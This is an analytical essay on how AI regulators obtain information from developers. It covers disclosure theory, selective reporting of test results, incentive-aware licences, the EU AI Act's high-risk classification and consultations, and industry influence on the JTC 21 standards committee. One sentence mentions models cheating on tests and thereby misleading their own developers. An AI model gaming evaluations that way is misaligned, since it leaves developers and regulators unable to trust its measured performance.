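If a permitted-use list allows a use only for systems that the regulator believes fail less than 12% of the time, the firm with the 20% failure rate can get permission by staying silent. A 10% limit would exclude it, but would also exclude every untested firm, even though their average failure rate is below 10%. Silence hides a bad result better when fewer firms have tested their systems. If 90% of firms had no test results, the regulator would estimate a silent firm's failure rate at 9.1%, barely above the average for all firms, compared with 17.2% if only 10% had none.

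Suspicion also gives untested firms a reason to test. In the case where half have no results, a firm that tests and reports only good results can expect the regulator to put its failure rate at 5.8% on average, compared with 11.5% if it does not test. The extra testing may not benefit the public. *What the Seller Won't Tell You (2009)* raises the question of whether sellers will do too little or too much testing and reporting when both are costly. When deciding whether to test, a firm counts the benefit of looking better than its rivals, which does little for anyone else unless the result changes a decision.

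A firm with many test results can also avoid the regulator's suspicion by choosing which ones to report. In one version of Milgrom's game, the firm reports the data most favourable to its case and leaves out the rest. For example, if a system fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no more than one failure in a 100-question test is about 4%. If the firm runs the test 20 times, the chance that at least one run looks this good is 53%. The firm can then hand over a genuine, checkable report that suggests a failure rate of 1% or less. A regulator that can verify the report but doesn't know about the other 19 runs can't tell that the firm picked its best result.

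The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Milgrom defines one piece of news as more favourable than another if it would raise anyone's estimate of quality, whatever they believed beforehand. A lower rate of dangerous answers meets this test, but many figures on AI systems do not. A chatbot that refuses 30% of medical questions may look careful to one official and useless to another, so a developer that withholds its refusal rate could be hiding a high figure or a low one. If the regulator doesn't know which to suspect, its suspicion cannot force the developer to disclose the rate.

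### Why a whole industry may stay quiet

Unravelling starts with a firm that gains by comparison with its rivals, but some facts would harm every firm, including the one that revealed them. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses how US regulators can get such facts. It quotes a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on the power to obtain information from those "who are most interested in not doing so".

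Coglianese and colleagues point out that regulators need to know what causes a harm, which remedies are feasible, what each would cost, and what new problems it might create, as well as how often a product fails. When Firestone tyres were blowing out on American roads, the road-safety agency had to work out how much heat, low pressure, tyre design and vehicle design each contributed. An AI regulator faces the same kind of question when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The fault may lie in the underlying model, in the product another company built on it, or in how people use it, and each possibility calls for a different rule.

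The working-paper version, *Securing Truth for Power*, explains why a firm that knows the answer may keep it to itself. A firm cannot take back information it has disclosed, and the government can use that information to regulate the entire sector. The industry therefore faces a collective-action problem, because all the firms gain if they all keep quiet, but one firm may still do better by speaking.

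This implies that firms will disclose some facts about AI more readily than others. A developer with a low failure rate has reason to publish it, since the figure sets it apart, and may welcome a rule that holds its competitors to the same standard. A developer that finds an attack that works on every company's chatbot has much less reason to tell a regulator, because the resulting rule would bind it too. Regulators who rely on what firms volunteer may therefore learn more about how systems differ than about the weaknesses they all share.

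Regulators usually cannot pay firms to talk. According to Coglianese and colleagues, the strategies regulators can use work best informally and out of public view, because other firms are likely to punish a "squealer". Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so the others could probably guess who had talked.

The article's most contested conclusion is that some closeness between a regulator and an individual firm, which critics would call capture, can serve the public if the firm shares useful information in return. Coglianese and colleagues therefore want administrative law to leave officials some privacy, and they argue that complete transparency would deprive the government of facts it needs. The European Commission leaned towards openness in its consultation on high-risk systems, which meant telling firms to leave out confidential facts.

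Outsiders cannot see what the regulator received in a private exchange or what it gave in return. A firm that speaks in confidence can also choose facts that favour its own product over a rival's, and the rival will not be there to correct them. Confidentiality is therefore better suited to facts the regulator can check itself than to advice.

### Rules that firms cannot game

Some economists and computer scientists have tried to design rules under which firms with bad systems choose to stay out of the market, so that the regulator does not need to find them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. In the paper's model, each provider knows how its own system performs, but the regulator sees only a limited number of test results, which vary by chance.

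The regulator charges a fee for market access and offers a menu of licences. Each licence ties what the provider may earn to its test results, up to a maximum. The regulator wants a menu on which every provider that breaks the requirement expects to earn no more than the fee, and every provider that meets it can find a profitable licence. If it succeeds, only providers that meet the requirement choose to enter.

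Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the set of failing systems is closed and convex. Closed is a technical condition about borderline cases, and convex means that any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing.

A rule with two tests can leave a regulator unable to admit only the providers that meet it. Suppose a diagnostic system must be right more than 80% of the time for men and also for women. System G scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and system H scores 70% for men and 95% for women, so both fail. A provider that sends each patient to G or H at random, with equal probability, scores 82.5% for both groups and passes, though it has improved neither system. Under any licence, the provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of what G and H would each earn alone. So if the mixture can earn more than the fee, at least one of the failing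 systems can too. The regulator must either let in a failing system or keep out a provider that meets the requirement.

Regulators tend to write conditions as checklists, and Singh and colleagues note that checklists usually have this flaw. A system that fails any one item fails overall, so the set of failures is typically not convex, even when each item is sound on its own. Worst-group accuracy, a common measure of fairness, has the same problem.

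They offer two solutions, each with a drawback. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing systems as failing, which blocks the trick but excludes some providers that meet the original requirement. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average, which firms cannot game but which removes the protection the checklist was meant to give. With equal weights and a minimum of 80%, system G would pass on its own with a score of 82.5%, despite being wrong for 30% of women.

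In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. One often relied on the background, because 95% of the water birds in its training pictures were on water. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence value was 250. After a calibration stage of 300 samples, the licence of the classifier that relied less on the background grew to the maximum value, while the other never earned back its fee. The difference came from hard pictures, such as water birds on land. The two performed almost identically on easy pictures, so a regulator using only typical cases would have learned little. A general-purpose chatbot is very different from these classifiers, because nobody can list its hard cases in advance.

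### When the firm does not know the answer

Sobel and Crawford, Milgrom and Holmström all assume that the informed party really is informed. For AI systems this is often false, because rare failures, models cheating on tests and unnoticed flaws in safeguards can mislead the developer too.

Even verifiable disclosure is less useful when the regulator does not know how often a system fails in daily use. A firm may show it a genuine test report with a failure rate of 1% when the rate in daily use is 20%. The regulator can confirm that the test took place and produced that figure, but this does not make the system any safer. Unravelling then leads firms to disclose test results, which help the regulator only as far as the tests predict failures in use.

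A firm's lack of knowledge does more harm under delegation. A firm that can choose freely but doesn't know the safe scope will pick the average safe scope plus *b*. With *b* at 0.1 it picks 0.6, and the regulator's average loss is 0.093, worse than the 0.083 from its own guess. Whether the regulator should still let the firm choose depends on how often the firm knows the safe scope. With *b* at 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, delegation beats guessing if the firm knows it in at least 12% of cases. With *b* at 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, the firm has to know it in at least 58% of cases. A regulator could therefore reasonably let a developer judge an ordinary use that it has studied for years, but not a new and poorly tested one.

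Firms can also choose whether to learn the truth. Ball and Gao study an agent that starts out ignorant and must spend effort to learn it. An agent with little influence over the decision gains little from learning, so a regulator that ignores firms gives them no reason to run tests for its benefit. Ball and Gao show that when the agent's bias is small, the best rule caps the agent's choices and also forbids those around the one an ignorant agent would like best.

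In the chatbot example, with *b* at 0.1, a firm that has not run tests prefers 0.6. Suppose the regulator keeps the cap at 0.9 and also forbids everything from just above 0.4 to just above 0.8. The untested firm must then choose 0.4, which it likes less. The regulator is no worse off, because its own guess would be 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from that. The firm's gain from learning the truth rises from 0.081 to 0.115. But when the firm has tested, the regulator's loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.014, because the ban rules out some well-founded choices. The ban therefore benefits the regulator only if it leads enough firms to test.

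A gap in a permitted-use list might mean allowing a health chatbot either to give general information or to assess patients under full medical duties, with nothing in between. A firm that had not tested its system could no longer settle for a vaguely defined middle option. The same calculation explains a surprising result in Ball and Gao's paper. For some levels of effort required to learn, a regulator does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because it gives up less to make ignorance unpleasant for the biased agent.

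Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, gives lobbyists who study regulation as an example of people who must spend money or effort to learn what they know. He finds that a sender in this position passes on everything it has learned, because it would not go to that trouble to learn something it meant to hide. This is reassuring about firms' honesty, but a regulator could find every statement in a developer's file true and still know nothing about the failures the developer chose not to look for.

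The case for delegation can reverse when firms choose what to study. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert decides how much to learn about what is best for itself and how much about what is best for the decision maker. An expert with the power to decide learns only what serves its own interests, but one that can only advise has to learn something useful to both sides, or the decision maker will discount what it says. Advice works better than delegation in the cases they study. A developer with the power to set the list of permitted uses might research which uses customers will pay for, while one that has to persuade a regulator would have more reason to research which uses go wrong.

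Deimen and Szalay's result and the one in the table support opposite conclusions because the firm acquires its knowledge at a different time in each. If a developer already knows how its system behaves from years of records of real use, a regulator does worse by treating it only as an adviser. If the important tests have yet to take place, the regulator should first consider which arrangement will get the right ones done.

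The licences that Singh and colleagues propose also depend on firms knowing their own systems, because a bad provider stays out only if it expects to lose money. A provider that wrongly believes its system meets the requirement will pay the fee and enter, but its earnings depend on the test results, so on average it will not recover the fee. Firms therefore have a reason to test their systems before they apply, and a firm that is mistaken bears part of the cost of its mistake.

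## How do developers' examples shape the EU's risk categories?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system (the firm that develops it and puts it on the market) usually decides which risk category the system belongs to, based mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it. Providers may also exempt some of their own systems from the strictest duties. The Commission is writing guidelines with many examples to keep these decisions consistent. It asked the public to suggest examples, and many of the firms it was asking will be bound by the categories.

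### The Act's categories

Article 5 of the Act contains the bans, of which there are now nine. Eight have applied since February 2025. As the European Commission lists them, they cover:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or school
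- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification for law enforcement in public places

The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. AI in a surgical robot is an example. It may also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers only some uses in each of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

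Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the Annex III category if the system meets any one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type. It may improve work that a person has already finished, or prepare material for an assessment that someone else will make. Or it may look for patterns in past human decisions, as long as it does not replace or influence them without proper human review. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

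The provider makes this judgement itself. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, meeting one condition is enough even if some risk remains, and nobody separately assesses how dangerous the system is. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can demand the written reasons, overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid its duties.

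Because authorities can overrule the provider, the theory of delegation predicts that it will choose a category with their reaction in mind.

### One recruitment tool, two descriptions

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is determined by the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. For example, a firm might sell a tool that helps employers with job descriptions. The two versions below are based on an example in the Commission's draft.

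The firm could describe the tool as a writing aid. A recruiter lists the tasks, skills and qualifications for a post, and the tool turns the list into a readable job description. To classify it, the firm goes through these steps:

1. It checks the bans in Article 5, and none of them covers writing job descriptions.
2. It checks Annex III, which lists recruitment. The tool falls under that entry if the firm means it to play a part in recruitment that affects applicants' prospects.
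3. It checks the four conditions. The recruiter has already chosen the requirements, so the Commission regards the tool as performing a narrow procedural task.
4. It checks for profiling. The tool evaluates nobody, so the exemption is available.
5. It records its reasons, registers the tool and sells it without the high-risk duties.

The firm could instead describe the tool as a recruitment assistant. The recruiter enters a short job summary, and the tool decides which qualifications an applicant needs. It might also compare applicants' CVs with the description and recommend the most suitable people. The outcome changes at step 3 because the tool now helps decide who has a chance of the job, which makes it high-risk. Scoring CVs would probably also count as profiling, which would rule out the exemption even if one of the four conditions applied.

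The same language model could power both products, so the category depends on which functions the firm offers and how it describes them. Under the European Commission's draft, a firm cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote them. If a firm presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose. Splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules does not avoid the category either, because the Commission assesses the modules together.

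A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. Developers' own usage policies, however, often rely on human review. An employer that uses an OpenAI model to rank job applicants may satisfy OpenAI's policy by having a person check the results, but the ranking tool would still be high-risk under EU law.

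If the firm sells only the writing aid and an employer uses it to rank CVs, the Act treats this as misuse. The employer can take on the provider's duties because it has changed the tool's purpose.

None of these steps depends on how often the tool makes mistakes. A CV-ranking system that misjudges 1% of applicants belongs to the same category as one that misjudges 20%. Accuracy matters later, when a high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements. This order makes sense because an official can read a brochure before a product has any record of use. But a provider that exempts its system never has to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. Its written reasons must cover the system's purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why it does not profile people, but they do not have to include test results.

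Errors can still matter in an exempt system. The Commission's draft exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. Suppose the tool misses a professional certificate on 5% of the CVs that mention one. If 400 applicants list the certificate, 20 of them will not appear when a recruiter searches for it. They will lose their chance at the job although neither the tool nor the recruiter has assessed them.

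### How the Commission collected examples

Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish classification guidelines with a comprehensive list of practical examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. The legal newsletter datalawgy gives the deadline as 2 February 2026 (*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

The Commission began consulting in good time. Steptoe's *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on the EU AI Act's rules* (2025), a law firm's summary, dates the consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025. IDPC's *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, reports that the Commission's stated reasons were to collect practical examples and clarify points of doubt. The Commission's AI Office held workshops for particular sectors in December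 2025 and then sent out a follow-up questionnaire.

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It invited comments until 23 June and later extended the period to 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so it is too early to know what the comments will change.

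There are practical reasons to ask firms for examples, since officials who write a list of uses cannot foresee every product, and a short legal phrase such as "evaluate candidates" has to cover very different ones. The draft guidelines apply this phrase to a system that tests would-be pilots' eyesight and to one that scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment. The Commission plans to keep collecting cases after it adopts the guidelines, through its help desk for firms and regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out systems under official supervision.

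### Who answered, and with what evidence

The finance trade body AFME, the industry alliance AIOTI and the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, among others, responded to the consultations on Article 6. The Commission does not seem to have published the number of respondents, though the earlier questionnaire on the Article 5 bans and the definition of an AI system drew about 380 responses.

CEPS found that firms and industry bodies sent nearly half of those responses, civil society organisations 14.1%, academics 10.7% and public authorities 8.1%. It concluded that information technology, the largest sector at 15.4%, was over-represented compared with its share of the economy, and that sectors such as transport (3.2%) and retail (2.5%) were under-represented.

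For each ban, the questionnaire asked whether respondents knew of a real system that met all the ban's elements, and whether they knew of one that needed clarification. The percentages below are shares of all responses, including those that left the question blank.

| Ban | Knew of a system that met the ban | Knew of a system that needed clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 26% | 24% |
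| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 21% | 19% |
| Social scoring | 19% | 22% |
| Predicting individual crime | 14% | 12% |
| Scraping faces | 16% | 11% |

Most respondents to the Commission's consultation gave no examples. Many of those who did named well-known cases, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the face-search company Clearview AI and COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Officials could have found these without a consultation. They had more to learn about products still in development, but firms had little reason to describe those in answers that the Commission might publish.

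CEPS's account of the answers on these five bans includes complaints about bias, wrongful arrests and opaque algorithms, but no figures for how often any particular system got things wrong.

The questionnaires partly explain this. The one on the 2026 draft asked which passages were unclear and which examples to add or remove. It allowed 1,500 characters for a comment on the general principles, 500 for many of the other comments and 2,500 for proposed examples. Like the 2025 form, it told respondents to leave out anything confidential. It did not ask for test results, and it left little room to explain what a test had measured. Economists argue that a firm's silence is bad news, but their argument assumes that the firm had a chance to speak and chose not to. Officials can conclude very little about a system when its developer leaves a failure rate out of a form like this.

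Two trade bodies used the space to argue about where the boundaries should be. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), BSA, the association for business software companies, objects to the passage on general-purpose systems. It wants the Commission to consider contract terms and usage policies, so that a system sold for general use, and clearly not designed for a particular high-risk use, stays out of the high-risk category. A customer that uses the system for a high-risk purpose would then take on the provider's duties.

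BSA's argument depends partly on the claim that providers may not be able to see or control what customers do with a general-purpose system. The Commission cannot check this claim from BSA's answer, and it is probably truer of some providers than of others. OpenAI, for example, uses automated and manual monitoring to look for forbidden uses of its services. BSA could have helped by explaining how much its members can see, and under which kinds of contract.

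ACT represents small app developers, many of whom build products on other companies' models. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), ACT asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow product does not become high-risk because of what the underlying model could do in theory, and that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) will not make a small firm responsible as a provider.

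BSA's and ACT's requests conflict, because BSA would move duties from the makers of general tools to the firms that adapt them, and ACT represents some of those firms. This conflict helps the Commission, since each group has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. But both groups want a clear written statement of purpose to carry more weight, and neither has a reason to argue for classifying systems by their measured performance.

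BSA also asked the Commission to state that standard cybersecurity products, such as tools for detecting threats, are not high-risk. It argued that the burden on companies would discourage good security practice. That may be right, but BSA did not say how often such tools miss an attack or lock out a legitimate user. The Commission would need those figures to judge what it gives up by leaving the tools out of the high-risk category.

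### What the draft took from the answers

It is hard to trace an example back to the person who suggested it, because the Commission does not name sources for its examples. IDPC (2025) reports that the Commission drew on the first consultation and other feedback when it wrote its guidelines on the bans. Outsiders can only compare what respondents asked for with what the Commission later wrote.

Several points in the Commission's guidance match questions that respondents raised. Respondents to the first questionnaire asked whether the ban on reading emotions at work covered remote and gig workers. The Commission's guidelines on the bans define a workplace broadly enough to include virtual spaces and self-employment. Respondents also asked whether analysing written text counts as reading emotions. In the 2026 draft's examples, software that infers emotions from how someone types uses biometric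 data, but software that infers them from the content of the text does not.

Financial firms had a similar worry about fraud checks. Some respondents wanted the Commission to state that the ban on predicting crime does not cover systems for detecting fraud and money laundering. The 2026 draft addresses the related question of which law enforcement uses are high-risk. It treats an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it as acting on its own behalf, so the firm's system is not high-risk under that heading.

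The Commission's draft guidelines also state, in the chapter on employment, that when a system falls under both the bans in Article 5 and the high-risk uses in Annex III, the ban prevails. Liberties (2025), a civil rights group, had asked for the guidelines to affirm that calling a use high-risk does not weaken the ban on it. It was concerned about biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, which appear in both places.

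For recruitment alone, the draft gives 20 examples: nine high-risk systems, six that fall outside the category, and five that would fall inside it but qualify for the exemption. None includes a failure rate. The pairs below are examples from the draft.

| Task | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Promotes the employer in general, without a vacancy | Chooses which social media users see an advertisement for a vacancy |
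| Handling CVs | Files CV information in a database that recruiters search | Searches CVs by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist |
| Matching people to jobs | Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs the tool | Ranks candidates, or suggests vacancies, for an employment agency |
| Checking past decisions | Looks for bias in anonymised records of finished recruitment | Looks for deviations before recruitment ends and evaluates the recruiters |

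Some of these pairs give firms clear guidance. The matching tools, for example, differ in who controls them, which an inspector could easily check. The two CV examples are much harder to tell apart, because in both a recruiter enters criteria and receives a set of people who meet them. A firm that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties could describe its product in the words of the exempt example, and an inspector would have to study the software to find out whether the description was accurate. The Commission seems unsure why the filing tool is exempt, since it calls the tool a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

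### Objections to the process

The most obvious objection concerns who responded. CEPS warned that the answers to the first questionnaire may not fully represent the people AI systems affect most. Answers that come mostly from industry will tend to include more examples of harmless products that a careless rule might catch than of harmful products it might miss, because the first kind of mistake is the one that costs firms money.

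Better representation would correct some of that imbalance, but it would not produce failure rates. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone whether it made a mistake. Rights groups can describe the cases that come to light, as they did with the Dutch benefits scandal, but only the firms' records or independent tests could show how many cases went unnoticed.

Respondents also worried that firms would exploit the wording. Some expected developers to relabel AI systems as ordinary software to avoid the Act. Others thought employers would use the medical and safety exceptions to justify constant monitoring of workers' emotions. Narrower definitions, which many other respondents wanted, could make relabelling easier. The Commission has partly addressed this concern by telling providers to interpret the exemption in Article 6(3) narrowly.

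### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research dates its adoption to 29 May, but *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The delay reduces the harm from the late guidelines because firms have longer to classify their systems before the duties begin.

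Under the Commission's draft guidelines, which already include the new dates, a provider that exempts its own system must still register it. This is strong evidence that the duty survived the amendment, but it is not conclusive because legislators gave their final approval after the draft came out.

Registration involves little paperwork, but it lets authorities know which providers have used the exemption. An authority needs to know this before it can demand a provider's written reasons. The Commission also encourages customers to consult the database before they buy. Without the database, an authority would depend largely on complaints and its own market checks, and a tool that quietly leaves out qualified applicants generates few complaints.

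The treatment of older systems is still in dispute. Article 111 of the Act applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The Commission kept this date in its draft, but BSA wants to move it to 2 December 2027 to match the new start of the rules. Under the Commission's version, a CV-ranking tool launched in early 2027 would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December of that year. Under BSA's, the provider could keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changed the design. A tool meant for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without a design change.

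## What do standards committees learn from firms, and who can check it?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to give systems that stay in the high-risk category an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not set that level for a CV-ranking tool or explain how to measure it. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, so the people who draft the standards will largely decide whether to limit a high-risk system's mistakes and where to set the limit.

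### From a legal duty to a standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements in product law, and private standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. The European Commission explained the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final text. The 2023 request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy (Hennessy and Mügge, *European standardization in flux*).

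CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a committee they set up in 2021, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Its experts draft the standards by consensus in working groups. The draft goes out for public comment, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on it. Each national body takes its position from a "mirror committee" of its members, which firms can join.

Finally, the Commission checks the standard against the law and the request. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after that publication. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

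### How "appropriate accuracy" becomes a test

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 are qualified. It rejects 40 of the qualified applicants and lets through 20 of the 900 who are not. If a standard measured accuracy as the share of correct decisions, the tool would score 94% despite rejecting 40% of the qualified applicants. A tool that rejected everybody would score 90%. A developer with records of real use knows how far apart accuracy and the share of qualified applicants rejected are for its own product, while the other people choosing the metric can only guess.

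A standard could also specify no numbers and instead require the provider to choose a metric, explain the choice, set its own minimum, test the tool and keep the results. A firm could meet this standard with the tool above if it chose the share of correct decisions as its metric and set the minimum at 90%.

Standards bodies tend to prefer procedures to outcomes. In *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, conceded that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, gave the example of bias in data. A standard might prescribe steps to detect and address it, and a company could complete them all and "the harm may still be there".

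Under the Commission's criteria for approving a standard, however, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests should be reproducible, and the requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

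The first standard to emerge, EN 18286, covers procedure because the legal duty behind it is procedural. Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers to run a quality management system, and the standard sets out how to define, implement and maintain one. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a maximum failure rate for recruitment tools.

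### What firms bring to the committee

The procedure the Commission described does not require firms to show the committee how often their systems fail, so firms decide for themselves what evidence to offer. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, but the Commission mentioned only two topics for these reports, progress on its request and the range of people taking part.

Firms' legal duties to disclose accuracy come later. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It must also keep test reports in its technical documentation, which national authorities can demand. The committee may therefore choose the metric without seeing the accuracy figures that customers later receive. For most high-risk systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so no outside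 body checks the figures before sale.

According to Shrishak, firms offer committees their internal policies. Drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and a company that already has a policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it as a starting point. The closer the final text stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Committee members learn from the policy how a large developer organises its testing, which is useful, but they do not learn whether the testing works.

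Firms can also influence European standards early, through international ones. CEN and CENELEC often adopt texts from the global bodies ISO and IEC, where industry has more influence. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO-IEC ones. It could identify editors for seven of the ISO-IEC texts, and six of those editors worked for companies.

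One of these texts, ISO/IEC 42001, caused more than a year's delay. American firms in particular wanted to use it as the EU's quality management standard. An expert who sat on both the European and global committees objected that the ISO-IEC definition of risk would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The Commission later rejected the text for this purpose because it dealt with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Officials could find this flaw by comparing two documents, without any company's data.

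Officials could not check a numerical limit in the same way. If a draft allowed CV-screening tools to reject up to 10% of qualified applicants, an official could confirm that the rule was clear and the test reproducible. But the firms would know how many qualified applicants their tools already rejected, and the official might not. If most tools on sale rejected only 3%, the rule would change nothing, and if they rejected 30%, it would force nearly every firm to improve its product or withdraw it.

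A firm has good reason not to share figures such as failure rates with the committee, because its competitors attend the meetings. The committee's code of conduct forbids members to reveal who said something, or whom that person works for, without consent. This rule protects the speaker from outsiders, but competitors who are present still hear the figures.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as members, and checked sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee.

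Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but that is doubtful because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from it.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) did not dispute that industry was in the majority. It called this "a functional feature of standards", which are highly technical, and said that more than 200 experts were registered. It also argued that civil society was much better represented than in work on other product-safety laws.

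A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman different figures, from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in that questionnaire. The Commission did not say how many people had answered, or whether independents included consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were counted as independents, its corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%, so both counts could be roughly right. Hennessy and Mügge cite another figure for the committee's size, over 1,000 experts, which would make the sample of 143 a small one.

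A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One experienced participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the text.

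Civil society groups have less time and money for standards work. Four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, receive EU funding to take part in standard-setting of all kinds. The trade unions' body, for example, gets an average of €366,000 a year. The four may speak in the working groups but cannot vote on the finished draft. Some still have influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer body ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

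### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give the public access to the committee's minutes and working papers, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The Commission's reply shows that it knows little about the people who write the drafts. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text. The committee's online platform shows them which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. An official may therefore not know that five people supporting a weaker test all work for companies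 that would fail the stricter one.

The Commission refused to release the minutes and working papers. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the EU's Court of Justice had never decided whether the public interest might require access to such documents.

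Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work before approval. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested how. Her suggestions are not binding, so the membership list and the minutes remain closed unless the Commission or the standards bodies decide otherwise.

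### Should the Commission write contested standards itself?

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want to take some standards away from the committees. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" plan. Standards bodies would keep the work they do well, such as writing standards that let products work together or that set minimum levels of health and safety protection. The European Commission would preside over the drafting when a product affects many groups whose interests conflict with the provider's, or when protecting them is politically contested, and would issue the result as "common specifications". Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's high-risk standards in this second group.

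They mainly argue that questions such as how much bias is acceptable are political, and that well-resourced firms can settle them in their own favour when the public cannot watch. Hennessy and Mügge add that policymakers may like standards bodies partly because these bodies resolve sensitive issues out of public view.

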